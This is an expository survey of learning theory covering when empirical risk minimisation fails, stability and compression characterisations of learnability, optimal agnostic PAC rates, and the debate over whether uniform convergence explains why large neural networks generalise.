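### When the choice of ERM matters

Suppose the newcomer asks islanders about a secret club. Members reply with the full membership list, and everyone else replies "no". The class has one hypothesis for every possible list, including the empty one, and there is no limit on the number of islanders.

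One version of ERM works well. If the newcomer hears a list, only one hypothesis fits that reply, and it is correct about everyone. If all the replies are "no", this version picks the hypothesis that the club is empty, which is wrong only about members. If members make up more than 5% of the population, the chance that 90 random islanders include none of them is below 1%.

Another version responds to a sample of "no" replies by guessing that everyone outside the sample is a member. This fits the sample equally well, but if the club is empty and the population is large, it is wrong about almost everyone. Uniform convergence would make both versions succeed, so the class doesn't have it. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) showed that ERM rules can differ in this way in multiclass problems, in sharp contrast to binary classification.

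The good version works even if islanders may lie. A list that nobody mentioned can correctly predict only "no" replies, and the empty list correctly predicts all of those. So either the empty list or one of the at most n lists in the sample always fits the replies at least as well as any other list. Each of these candidates depends on at most one reply, which leaves at least n − 1 independent replies to test it. When n is 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the n + 1 candidates show that all their gaps are below 0.03 with probability at least 99%.

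David and colleagues extend this argument to any learner whose output depends on only k of the n examples. Such a learner's gap is at most of order √(k·ln(n/k)/n), however large the class. They prove that under the 0–1 loss, with any number of labels, a class is learnable exactly when it has a compression scheme, a rule that can fit every realisable sample using a fraction of its examples that tends to zero as n grows. For a learnable class, roughly ln n examples are enough. Compression therefore characterises learnability even when the number of labels is infinite, where uniform convergence does not.

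If the number of labels is finite, every ERM succeeds on a learnable class, but a bad one can need more examples than necessary. *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014) shows that for some linear classes the sample complexity of a bad ERM has an extra factor that depends on the number of labels. Picking at random among the hypotheses that fit the data doesn't always help. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the examples are lists, and such a rule can need more of them as the lists get longer, although the number an optimal learner needs does not depend on their length.

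### A convex problem that defeats ERM

The example of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is more damaging, because ERM has no choice to make. Each hypothesis is a point h in a ball of radius 1 in a space with infinitely many coordinates. Each example is a point x in the same ball, together with a record of which of its coordinates someone observed. The loss is the distance between h and x over the observed coordinates only:

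ℓ(h, z) = √( sum of (hᵢ − xᵢ)² over the observed i ).

This loss is bounded and convex in h, and moving h by some distance changes the loss by at most that distance. Suppose x is always 0 and, in each example, a separate fair coin flip decides whether each coordinate is observed. The best hypothesis is h = 0, with zero risk. But with infinitely many coordinates, any finite sample almost surely leaves some coordinate j unobserved. The hypothesis with hⱼ = 1 and zeros elsewhere then has zero empirical risk but a population risk of 1/2. The same problem can occur with finitely many coordinates. For 20 examples, about a million coordinates give a 63% chance that at least one is never observed.

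ERM could still choose h = 0 here. To prevent this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a small term to the loss, 0.01 times the sum of 2⁻ⁱ(hᵢ − 1)², which pulls every coordinate towards 1. On coordinates never observed in the sample, no other part of the empirical risk opposes this pull, so the minimiser, which is now unique, lies on the surface of the ball. For any h on the surface, the coordinates observed in a new example carry on average half of its squared length. The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is at least the number itself, so the population risk of h is at least 1/2. The risk of h = 0 is at most 0.01, so ERM fails at every sample size.

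Stochastic gradient descent succeeds on the same problem. It starts at h₁ = 0 and uses each example once. At step t, it subtracts η times the gradient of the loss on example t from h_t. If the result is outside the ball, it moves to the nearest point inside. It outputs the average of h₁, …, hₙ.

To see why this works, compare h_t with any fixed h* in the ball. By convexity, each step changes the squared distance to h* by at most

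−2η·( ℓ(h_t, z_t) − ℓ(h*, z_t) ) + η²ρ²,

where ρ, the fastest rate at which the loss can change, is just over 1. The squared distance starts at no more than 1 and can't become negative. Adding up the steps therefore shows that the average of ℓ(h_t, z_t) − ℓ(h*, z_t) is at most 1/(2ηn) + ηρ²/2, which is about 1/√n when η = 1/√n.

Since h_t depends only on earlier examples, it is independent of example t, so the expected value of ℓ(h_t, z_t) is the expected population risk of h_t. By convexity, the loss of the averaged predictor is at most the average loss of the h_t. The expected excess risk of the output is therefore at most about 1/√n, or 0.01 with 10,000 examples. This argument does not rely on comparing empirical and population risk across the whole class.

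### Stability

Minimising the training loss plus a penalty also solves the convex problem, and the reason applies far more widely. A learner A is stable if replacing one example barely changes the loss of its output. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the sample S with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example zᵢ′. Then

E[ L_D(A(S)) − L_S(A(S)) ] = (1/n)·Σ E[ ℓ(A(S), zᵢ′) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ′) ].

Both losses on the right are for the same example, which the learner has seen only in the second case. The identity holds because zᵢ and zᵢ′ come from the same distribution, so a learner's expected loss on its own i-th example is the same for both samples. The expected generalisation gap therefore equals the average reduction in loss on an example from including it in the training set. For the bad ERM in the club example, seeing an islander can turn an almost certain mistake on that islander into a correct prediction.

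Now let the learner minimise L_S(h) + (λ/2)·‖h‖², where ‖h‖ is the length of h. With the penalty, this objective rises by at least (λ/2)·r² at distance r from its minimiser. Suppose that replacing one example moves the minimiser by r. The old and new objectives differ only in two losses, each divided by n, and moving by r changes each loss by at most ρr. Comparing the two minimisers under both objectives gives λr² ≤ 2ρr/n, so r is at most 2ρ/(λn). No loss therefore changes by more than 2ρ²/(λn), which also bounds the expected gap. The penalty adds at most λ/2 to the excess risk, because no hypothesis is longer than 1. With λ = 2ρ/√n, the expected excess risk is at most 2ρ/√n, or about 0.02 with 10,000 examples.

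*Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* shows that the penalty does not work by restricting the learner to a smaller class. In a ball of any radius r, the point at distance r along an unobserved coordinate has a gap of r/2. A restriction would need a radius that shrinks towards 0 when x is always 0 and stays near 1 when x is always a point on the surface, and the learner isn't told which case it faces.

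If we instead keep λ fixed and count the penalty as part of the original loss, ERM itself becomes stable and succeeds. Uniform convergence still fails, even among hypotheses very close to the best one. With λ = 1/2, for example, the point at distance 0.2 along an unobserved coordinate has a population risk of 0.11 and an empirical risk of 0.01. ERM is therefore not strictly consistent in Vapnik's sense. No hypothesis here is best for all distributions, so his condition excludes more than trivial cases.

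Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, for a bounded loss, a problem is learnable if and only if some stable rule comes close to minimising the empirical risk on large samples. Stability alone is not enough, since a rule that ignores the data is perfectly stable. A rule that meets both requirements has a small expected gap between its risk and its empirical risk, and its empirical risk is close to the minimum, so its excess risk is small.

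For the converse, any successful learner can be made stable by training it on only the first √n examples. With 10,000 examples, the new rule uses only 100, so replacing one of the 10,000 at random has a 99% chance of leaving its output unchanged. The new rule still succeeds, though it needs more examples to reach the same accuracy. The other 9,900 examples act as a test set, so its average loss on all 10,000 is close to its population risk, which is close to the lowest in the class.

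It remains to show that no hypothesis has a much lower training loss. The learner must work for every distribution, including the one that draws examples at random from S. The lowest possible risk under that distribution is inf L_S, so when the learner is trained on a few examples from S, its loss on the whole of S must be close to inf L_S. Those examples are also drawn from D, so its loss on S is again close to its population risk. In a learnable problem, the lowest training loss therefore can't stay far below the lowest population risk, even without uniform convergence.

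The theorem does not specify which stable rule to use. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a universal method that searches over all possible learning rules for the best combination of stability and low training loss, but nobody could run it in practice.

### Rules that leave some answers blank

A partial concept is a yes-or-no rule that is undefined on some inputs. For example, a halfspace might be undefined within a distance γ of its boundary, which is a way to assume that few data points lie there. Only labellings with no undefined points count towards shattering. If the data lie in a ball of radius 1 and the boundary passes through its centre, these halfspaces have VC dimension at most 1/γ² in any number of dimensions. In the agnostic problem, an undefined point counts as an error.

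ERM can fail when rules may leave blanks, even if the VC dimension is 1. Suppose the class contains, for every set A of papayas, one rule that answers "tasty" on A and another that answers "not tasty" on A, and both leave all other papayas blank. No rule gives both answers, so the class cannot shatter two papayas. If all papayas are tasty and no two look alike, the rule that answers "tasty" only on the sample has zero empirical risk and a population risk of 1. The problem is still easy to learn, because no rule does better than giving its one answer everywhere. The learner only has to find out which of the two answers is right more often.

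Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, settled in November 2026 how many examples such classes need in general. For VC dimension d, the number is of order

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

the same as for rules without blanks. The best earlier upper bound had an additional factor of ln²(d/ε) on the dimension term.

Zou's proof uses a modified Rademacher complexity in which a blank counts as a mismatch with either random sign. In the papaya example, a rule can match either the positive signs or the negative ones but not both, so the modified complexity is about 0.8/√n. The ordinary complexity of the losses can be 1/2 at every sample size, because a blank can turn any correct answer into an error. Zou points out that the modified bound therefore doesn't imply uniform convergence. The bound still leads to a learner that predicts each label from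 all the other examples, and combining these predictions gives a complete yes-or-no rule.

### Controlling only the hypotheses near the best one

Uniform convergence can also hold but give too pessimistic a rate. By the basic inequality, the excess risk of ERM is at most the error in the sample estimate of the difference in risk between its output ĥ and the best hypothesis in the class, h*. Under the 0–1 loss, their losses differ only where their predictions do. If their predictions differ with probability r, the average difference in their losses over n examples has a standard deviation of at most √(r/n), which is small when r is small.

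With two labels, ĥ and h* can differ only where one of them is wrong, so r is at most 2L* + E. Suppose that for all hypotheses within r of h* at once, the sample's error in the comparison is at most √(ar), where a is of order d/n. Then

E ≤ √( a·(2L* + E) ), and therefore E ≤ √(2aL*) + a.

With a = 0.001 and L* = 0, the first inequality turns the trivial bound E ≤ 1 into E ≤ 0.032. Putting 0.032 back in gives 0.0056, then 0.0024, and further rounds approach 0.001. With L* = 1%, the final bound is about 0.0055. This is called localisation, because after each round we need to control only the hypotheses still close enough to h* for ERM to choose. van der Laan presents it in three steps: establishing the basic inequality, bounding the hypotheses within a given distance, and solving the resulting inequality for E.

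Solving for the number of examples gives roughly L*d/ε² + d/ε. For rectangles with L* = 1% and ε = 0.005, this is 2,400 examples, compared with 160,000 for d/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms in both.

A fast rate is sometimes possible even when L* is large. Suppose that, for each appearance, papayas that look that way are tasty either at least 70% of the time or at most 30% of the time, and h* always predicts the likelier answer. Disagreeing with h* on an appearance then raises the expected loss on those papayas by at least 0.4, so r is at most 2.5E. The inequality becomes E ≤ √(2.5aE), so E is at most 2.5a, or 0.0025 in the example, even if L* is 30%.

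The simplification was to treat a as independent of r. Close to h* there may still be very many different hypotheses, which adds a logarithm. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, give the resulting bound for ERM. With probability at least 1 − δ, its excess risk is at most of order

√( L*·(d·ln(1/L*) + ln(1/δ))/n ) + (d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n.

### Halfspaces with and without the logarithms

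*A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (Kontorovich and Larsen, May 2026) shows that whether these logarithms are necessary depends on the class. In two or more dimensions, they are necessary for halfspaces whose boundary can lie anywhere.

To see where a logarithm comes from, suppose D is uniform over 2,000 points on a circle, every correct answer is "yes", and we draw n = 10,000 examples. On average, the sample misses about 13 of the points. A straight line can separate any one of them from all the others, so some halfspace makes no mistakes on the sample but has an error of 1/2,000, which is 5/n. With more examples, we can spread D over fewer points per example and the sample will still miss some, so the error becomes a growing multiple of 1/n, of order ln(n)/n.

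If the points lie in a plane and the boundary must pass through the origin, the logarithm of n disappears from the bound. Such a rule labels a point by its direction alone, so turning its boundary away from the true one creates two opposite wedges where the labels are wrong, and these wedges grow as the boundary turns further. If a rule with error above ε makes no mistake on the sample, then no sample point lies in the smallest pair of wedges, turned the same way, that has probability at least ε. For each way of turning, clockwise or anticlockwise, the chance of this is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. A union bound over these two events shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits the sample has error at most ln(2/δ)/n.

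When the rules make mistakes, Kontorovich and Larsen find a similar result for any group of rules whose risks are close, such as those between 1% and 2%. A guarantee for all risk levels at once has an extra term of ln ln n, which is about 2.6 for a million examples. They prove that this term is unavoidable, and believe theirs is the first proof that a guarantee for all risk levels together must be weaker than a guarantee for one.

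### Why learners have to leave the class

When L* is a constant such as 20%, ERM's excess risk has the best possible order, √(d/n). Hanneke and colleagues prove that when L* is small, the excess risk of any proper learner, including ERM, can exceed the best possible order by a factor of √ln(1/L*). For some classes, every proper learner has, under some distribution, an excess risk of at least order √(L*·d·ln(1/L*)/n) with probability at least 1/16. This holds when L* is between a constant multiple of d·ln(n/d)/n and a small constant.

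The construction uses a class in which every rule is wrong somewhere. In the simplest case, there are 100 trees and all their papayas are tasty, but each rule calls the papayas from exactly one tree "not tasty". The best rule picks the tree that produces the fewest papayas. If the trees produce nearly equal amounts, a sample of 10,000 contains about 100 papayas from each, give or take 10. The lowest of the 100 counts is typically around 75, so even a tree with a true share of 0.8% may not stand out. The logarithm comes from having to find one slightly rarer tree among many. A learner that can use rules outside the class can call every papaya tasty and make no mistakes.

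For other problems, it is less obvious what an improper learner should do. The algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues searches for two nearly optimal rules that often disagree. Suppose each is wrong on 5% of papayas and they disagree on 2%. Exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so they share errors on only 4% of papayas, and the error rate where they agree is about 4.1%. The algorithm repeats the search on the papayas where they agree until the lowest error rate there is small enough that the logarithm doesn't matter. It then trains one rule for the papayas on which the two rules in every pair agree, and another for the rest. If no such pair exists, the nearly optimal rules rarely disagree, and localisation removes the logarithm for ERM.

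This was the first learner that provably outperforms ERM in the agnostic setting, but its bound had a factor of ln⁵(n/d) in the term that matters when L* is very small. In August 2026, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, removed it. With probability at least 1 − δ, their learner's excess risk is at most a constant times

√( L*·(d + ln(1/δ))/n ) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

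This matches a lower bound that follows from work by Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi and holds even for improper learners. The new learner is deterministic and usually improper, and it does not need to know L* or δ.

Part of its construction starts from ERM. To predict one missing label, the learner picks about half of the other examples at random, fits the best hypothesis in the class to them, and records that hypothesis's prediction. Averaging over all such choices gives a prediction that can't depend on the missing label, and Rademacher complexity bounds the total error when each label is left out in turn. A graph argument then makes the bound depend on how many mistakes the best hypothesis makes on the sample. Finally, the learner averages rules trained on successively larger parts of the sample and rounds the result to "yes" or "no".

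The table compares the orders of excess risk, leaving out the confidence terms.

| Learner | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| ERM | √(L*·d·ln(1/L*)/n) + d·ln(n/d)/n |
| Hanneke and colleagues, 2024 | √(L*·d/n) + d·ln⁵(n/d)/n |
| Mathiasen and colleagues, August 2026 | √(L*·d/n) + d/n |
| Lower bound for all learners | √(L*·d/n) + d/n |

None of this is a practical reason to abandon ERM. At L* = 1%, the factor √ln(1/L*) is about 2.1, so ERM might need between four and five times as much data in the worst case. The constant in the theorem of Mathiasen and colleagues is 700 million, so for rectangles with L* = 1% and δ = 0.01, their bound requires more than 10²⁰ papayas to guarantee an excess risk of at most 1%. The theorem establishes how the optimal risk depends on n, d and L*, but not how much data a learner needs in practice.

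### Labels that never vary

Agnostic learning can be just as hard when a fixed function determines every label as when the labels are random, because an irregular function's labels can look random. But a fixed function does help if any two rules in the class disagree on at most K inputs, where K is called the diameter of the class. A learner can then memorise the correct labels of the inputs it has seen.

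In November 2026, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, combined memorisation with ERM. At a fixed confidence, their learner needs at most about

K^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/ε

examples, up to logarithmic factors, and for some classes no learner can do better. The word "deterministic" in the title refers to the labels. The previous upper bound grew in proportion to K/ε.

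The cube root comes from balancing memorisation against guessing. Suppose two rules give opposite answers on K = 1,000 types of papaya, and the sample contains 100 of these types, once each. The learner memorises those 100 and must guess which rule is better on the other 900. The 100 examples reveal the better rule only if its lead is larger than about 10 percentage points. If the sample contained many more types, the memorised answers would make up for a wrong guess. If it contained far fewer, the types would be too rare to add much error. At the balance, each type has probability 0.1/n, so together they have probability 100/n. Choosing the wrong rule when the lead is 10 points then adds about 10/n to the error, which is K^(1/3)/n.

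### One distribution at a time

All the rates so far hold for the least favourable distribution at each sample size. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, fix the distribution D first and ask how fast the expected excess risk falls, with constants that may depend on D. For a finite class it falls exponentially, because the best and second-best risks differ by a fixed amount and the chance of confusing them shrinks exponentially. For an infinite class, the guaranteed rate is either as close to exponential as we like or slightly faster than 1/√n, or there is no guaranteed rate at all.

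Suppose we ask yes-or-no questions about one input after another, choosing each input based on the earlier answers. An infinite class has a nearly exponential rate if no way of choosing the inputs lets us continue forever with both answers always possible. Thresholds don't meet this condition, because we can always ask about a softness between two earlier ones. Their rate is slightly faster than 1/√n, as it is for every infinite class of finite VC dimension that doesn't meet the condition.

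Some classes of infinite VC dimension pass the test. Suppose there are infinitely many islands, with k trees on the k-th, and the class contains every rule that labels trees "yes" on at most one island. The class shatters each island's set of trees, so it lacks uniform convergence and no distribution-free sample size exists. But once a tree on island k is labelled "yes", at most 2ᵏ rules remain, so the questions must end. Under any fixed D, the excess risk of a suitable learner therefore falls almost exponentially.

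## Does uniform convergence explain why large neural networks generalise?

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights on the connections between them. Large networks can have far more weights than training examples and still predict well on new data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed with a simple experiment that uniform convergence over all the functions such a network can compute does not explain this.

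### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang et al. (2017) trained standard image classifiers twice, once on the true labels and once on a copy of the data in which each label was replaced with a randomly chosen class. The datasets were CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. None of the runs below used explicit regularisation, meaning any technique added to discourage overfitting.

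| Data and network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Inception (1.6 million weights) | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet (1.4 million weights) | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

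Test accuracy on random labels can be no better than guessing, but training accuracy is surprisingly high. Zhang and colleagues did not adjust the training settings for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer.

The experiment comes close to measuring Rademacher complexity. If a class can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample, some hypothesis has loss 1 exactly where the random sign is +1, so R_S of the loss class is about 1/2. The bound on the gap is twice that, about 1, which is vacuous. A tighter proof would not fully fix this, because by the lower bound on the expected gap proved earlier, the largest gap in such a class is on average at least 0.249 with 50,000 examples, even when the labels are true. The trained Inception network had a gap of only 0.14.

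Explicit regularisation doesn't explain why these networks generalise. The networks in the table generalised without it, and Inception still fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label results also count against the possibility that training reaches only a simple part of the class. If that part were simple, the gap between training and test error would be small whatever the labels. Random labels force a high test error, so the training error would also have to be high, but it was close to zero.

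This reasoning uses a single reachable set for all distributions. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that such a set includes every function that training could produce from any data, however unlikely. Training on real photographs with true labels may reach a much simpler set than training on random labels. So the natural reply to Zhang and colleagues is to fix the distribution and apply uniform convergence only to the networks that training is likely to produce.

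### Bounds that grow with more data

One way to describe that smaller set is by the size of the weights. For linear predictors with weight vectors of length at most B and inputs of typical length R, the Rademacher complexity is at most BR/√n, however many weights there are. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) started from zero tends to find the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Similar bounds for networks depend on how far the weights move during training and on each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input.

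Zhang and colleagues had already found that the length of a solution can be a poor guide to its test error. When they fitted a linear model to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, preprocessing the images cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the length of the solution from about 220 to 390.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a more serious problem. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST samples of different sizes, updating the weights after every example. They stopped training each network once it classified 99% of its sample correctly by a fixed margin.

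| Quantity | Growth with n | Effect of ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | 2.7 times smaller |
| Distance of the weights from their starting point | at least n^0.4 | at least 2.5 times larger |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | n | 10 times larger |
| Two published bounds on the gap | at least n^0.68 | at least 4.8 times larger |

More training data therefore improved the networks but worsened the guarantees. Measuring distance from a better centre would not help, because networks trained from the same starting point on two independent samples also ended up further apart as n grew. The problem was less severe when each update used a larger batch of examples. These results leave open whether the reachable set has a better description than these norms, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for a case where no description would work.

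### A linear classifier that fails on a mirrored sample

Their example is a linear classifier. Each data point has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two groups of coordinates. The signal coordinates equal 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The N noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 32/N, so the squared length of the noise is about 32.

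The learner starts with all weights at zero and adds y times the input for each training example. The signal weights become 2nu, and the noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The classifier predicts the sign of the weighted sum of the input's coordinates. The score is this sum multiplied by the true label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. With n = 1,000 and N = 1,000,000, the scores are as follows.

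| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh example | 4 | random, with standard deviation about 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about +32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

In a million dimensions, a fresh noise vector is almost perpendicular to the noise weights, so it contributes little, and the classifier is wrong on about 0.004% of fresh examples. But a training example's own noise vector is one of the terms in the noise weights, so it contributes its squared length of 32. Reversing that vector makes the contribution −32, which outweighs the signal.

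Let S′ be the sample S with all its noise reversed. The classifier trained on S misclassifies every example in S′. Since a Gaussian distribution is symmetric, S′ is as likely to be drawn as S.

The most restricted class contains only the classifiers that the learner produces from a set of "typical" samples, which can be any set with total probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, at most 10% of samples S are untypical, and the mirrored sample S′ is untypical for at most another 10%, so both are typical for at least 80% of samples. Almost all the classifiers trained on these samples have a population risk near 0.004%, but each has an empirical risk of 1 on S′. A two-sided bound that covers all typical samples must therefore be close to 1. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that for every ε > 0, if N is large enough compared with n, the learner's gap is at most ε with high probability, but the smallest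 possible two-sided bound is at least 1 − ε.

The memorisers failed in a similar way, because each had its own misleading sample. The difference is that the misleading sample here makes a good predictor look terrible, whereas a memoriser's sample made a bad predictor look perfect.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. They trained it on between about 4,000 and 65,000 examples to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, although they had the same distribution as the original sample. Its learned boundary lay between the spheres almost everywhere but bulged around each training point.

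Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale, with tiny irregularities that rarely affect fresh data. Their sphere experiment supports this for one artificial task. Their results don't rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

### Is a two-sided bound too much to ask?

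The classifiers in this example look worse on S′ than they really are, and this kind of error does not harm ERM. Bartlett and Long point out that the result would matter for proving that a learner has *poor* accuracy. It does not rule out using uniform convergence to guarantee good accuracy.

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) explains why a one-sided version of the result is impossible. If a learner's output usually has low population risk, we can call a sample typical when it leads to such an output. Every hypothesis in the restricted class then has low population risk, so its population risk cannot be far above its empirical risk on any sample. But we can choose the class this way only if we already know that the learner succeeds, so a useful proof would have to establish the one-sided bound in another way.

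Existing methods do not separate the two directions of the gap. Rademacher complexity bounds both at once, so if the two-sided gap is close to 1, the Rademacher bound on the one-sided gap is vacuous too. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayesian bounds, which cover predictors drawn at random from a distribution and are usually one-sided, are also nearly vacuous in their examples. Their result is therefore strong evidence against the methods in use in 2019, but much weaker evidence against uniform convergence itself.

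### A surrogate for the learned predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the learned predictor ĥ may belong to no suitable class, and apply uniform convergence to a similar predictor Q instead. For any Q,

L_D(ĥ) − L_S(ĥ) = [L_D(ĥ) − L_D(Q)] + [L_D(Q) − L_S(Q)] + [L_S(Q) − L_S(ĥ)].

Only the middle bracket needs uniform convergence. The other brackets compare ĥ with Q on the same data and have to be bounded by a different argument.

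For Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, we can get Q by setting the noise weights to zero. Q makes no mistakes and has so few remaining weights that uniform convergence is easy to prove. We then need to show that the noise weights cause few errors on fresh data, which follows from the geometry of high dimensions. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered Q and objected that a bound for it would not fully explain why the original classifier generalises. Negrea and colleagues agree that uniform convergence is then only part of the explanation.

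Their own example uses strings of 2d bits. The learned rule is right about every string except those made by flipping every bit of a training string. With 40 bits and 1,000 training strings, it is wrong on fewer than one string in a billion. But the flipped sample is as likely as the original, and the rule is wrong on every string in it, so the two-sided gap is almost 1, as before.

They construct Q by discarding the first k bits of each training string, filling them in at random, and averaging the predictions of the resulting rules. Discarding 20 of the 40 bits is enough to bound the expected gap of the original rule by about 0.7%. If they discard all 40, Q no longer depends on the data, and uniform convergence is trivial because the class contains only one predictor. If they discard none, Q is the same as ĥ. Negrea and colleagues warn that the method is uninformative at both extremes, so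 a useful surrogate must keep some but not all of the information in the sample.

### Regression with noisy labels

We can compare the replies precisely in linear regression. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro study a version in which each input has a few signal features with variance 1 and an enormous number of junk features with total variance λ. The label is a linear function of the signal plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The learner takes the shortest weight vector that *interpolates* the data, meaning it fits every label exactly, including the noise.

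With enough junk features, the junk parts of different examples are almost perpendicular, so the learner can fit the noise in each label using that example's own junk direction. A new example is almost perpendicular to all of these directions, so the fitted noise barely affects the prediction for it. If λ grows more slowly than n, the population risk tends to σ², the lowest possible value.

Since the training loss is zero, a bound on the gap must also tend to σ² to prove this. Zhou and colleagues show that no two-sided bound can do so, even over the smallest class. If we reverse the junk features and train again, the new predictor fits the noise in the original sample with the wrong sign. Its error on each example is about twice the noise, so its loss on that sample is about 4σ² and the gap is about 3σ². Over all weight vectors no longer than the learned one, the largest two-sided gap grows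 without limit.

They conjectured that the one-sided gap over this larger class also grows without limit. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) proved this for any problem with at least one signal feature, in an appendix to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose n = 10,000, λ = 100 and the true weights are short. The class then has a squared radius of about 100σ². Consider a predictor that puts half of this squared radius on a signal feature and half on a combination of junk features chosen to cancel a tenth of the signal feature's effect on the sample. The cancellation doesn't occur on fresh data, so the training loss is about 41σ² and the population risk is about 51σ², a gap of about 10σ². If λ = √n, this gap grows like n^(1/4).

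So using one-sided bounds does not solve the problem for the class of short weight vectors. But a learner that fits the data exactly would never output a predictor with a training loss of 41σ².

### Counting only predictors that fit the data

Zhou and colleagues therefore take the largest gap only over weight vectors that have zero training loss and are not too long, much as we counted only hypotheses with no mistakes on the sample in the realisable argument for finite classes. They prove that the highest population risk among interpolating weight vectors at most α times as long as the shortest one tends to α²σ². With α = 1, the risk of the shortest interpolator tends to σ², the lowest possible. An interpolator 10% longer has a risk of at most 1.21σ² in the limit, which is useful because training rarely finds the shortest one exactly.

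Their theorem needs the number of junk features to go to infinity before n does. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to Gaussian inputs in general. Let T be the mean squared length of an input. With high probability, every interpolating weight vector of length at most B has a population risk of at most about

B²·T/n,

provided B is at least the length of the true weights w*. If the variance is spread over many more than n directions, the shortest interpolator has length at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T). Substituting this for B gives a risk of at most about

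(σ + ‖w*‖·√(T/n))².

With n = 10,000, T = 100 and both σ and ‖w*‖ equal to 1, the bound is 1.21, ignoring correction terms that vanish in the limit. The bound tends to σ² if T/n tends to zero. This requires the constant in front of B²·T/n to be 1, since a constant of 2 would give a limit of 2σ². An older bound for general distributions had a constant of 200,000 and a factor of ln³n.

Koehler and colleagues' proof depends on Gaussian inputs. They see no reason to think the result holds only for such inputs, but they leave open whether it extends to other distributions.

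In classification, requiring zero training error and short weights can be too weak a restriction. Reversing the signal weights of Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier leaves the length of its weight vector unchanged. The training examples still have positive scores of about 32 − 4 = 28, so the training error is still zero. But fresh examples now score about −4, so the new classifier misclassifies more than 99.99% of them. One-sided uniform convergence therefore fails with a bounded loss, even among classifiers that fit the data. Fitting the data restricts a classifier less than it restricts an interpolator in regression, because the classifier only has to get the sign right on the training examples rather than match every label exactly.

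### What a bound can learn from the output alone

Bartlett and Long proved a limit on bounds for the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator, whether or not the bounds come from uniform convergence. Their result covers bounds that depend only on the learned weights, the sample size and δ. Such a bound must be valid for a broad family of distributions and must not get much worse when the sample grows slightly. They construct distributions for which the true excess risk is at most of order 1/√n, but for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

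The proof compares two situations. In the first, every input is new, and fitting the noise does no harm. In the second, inputs come from a finite list only a constant factor longer than the sample, so many training inputs come up again. If an input appeared once in the sample, the learner predicts its noisy training label. The fresh label has independent noise, so the expected loss on that input is 2σ² instead of σ². If an input appeared several times, the learner fits the average of its labels. Bartlett and Long adjust the label noise in the first situation to match these averages, so that the learned weights have the same distribution in both. A bound that depends only on the learned weights must be large enough to hold in the second situation, which makes it far too large for the first.

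Koehler and colleagues reply that their bound uses the training loss, which this theorem excludes. The training loss does distinguish the two situations, because if the same input appears twice with different labels, no predictor can fit both and the loss is above zero. Their bound also uses T, a property of the distribution. The two results are compatible, and together they show that a good bound for interpolators needs more information than the learned weights contain.

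### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The question is still open for practical networks. Ebtekar and colleagues (September 2026) list both "meaningful negative results" and "some positive indications", and consider it unclear whether explanations based on uniform convergence apply. The tight positive results above concern linear regression and constructed examples. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) argues that no single classical mechanism, including stability, should be expected to account for every case.

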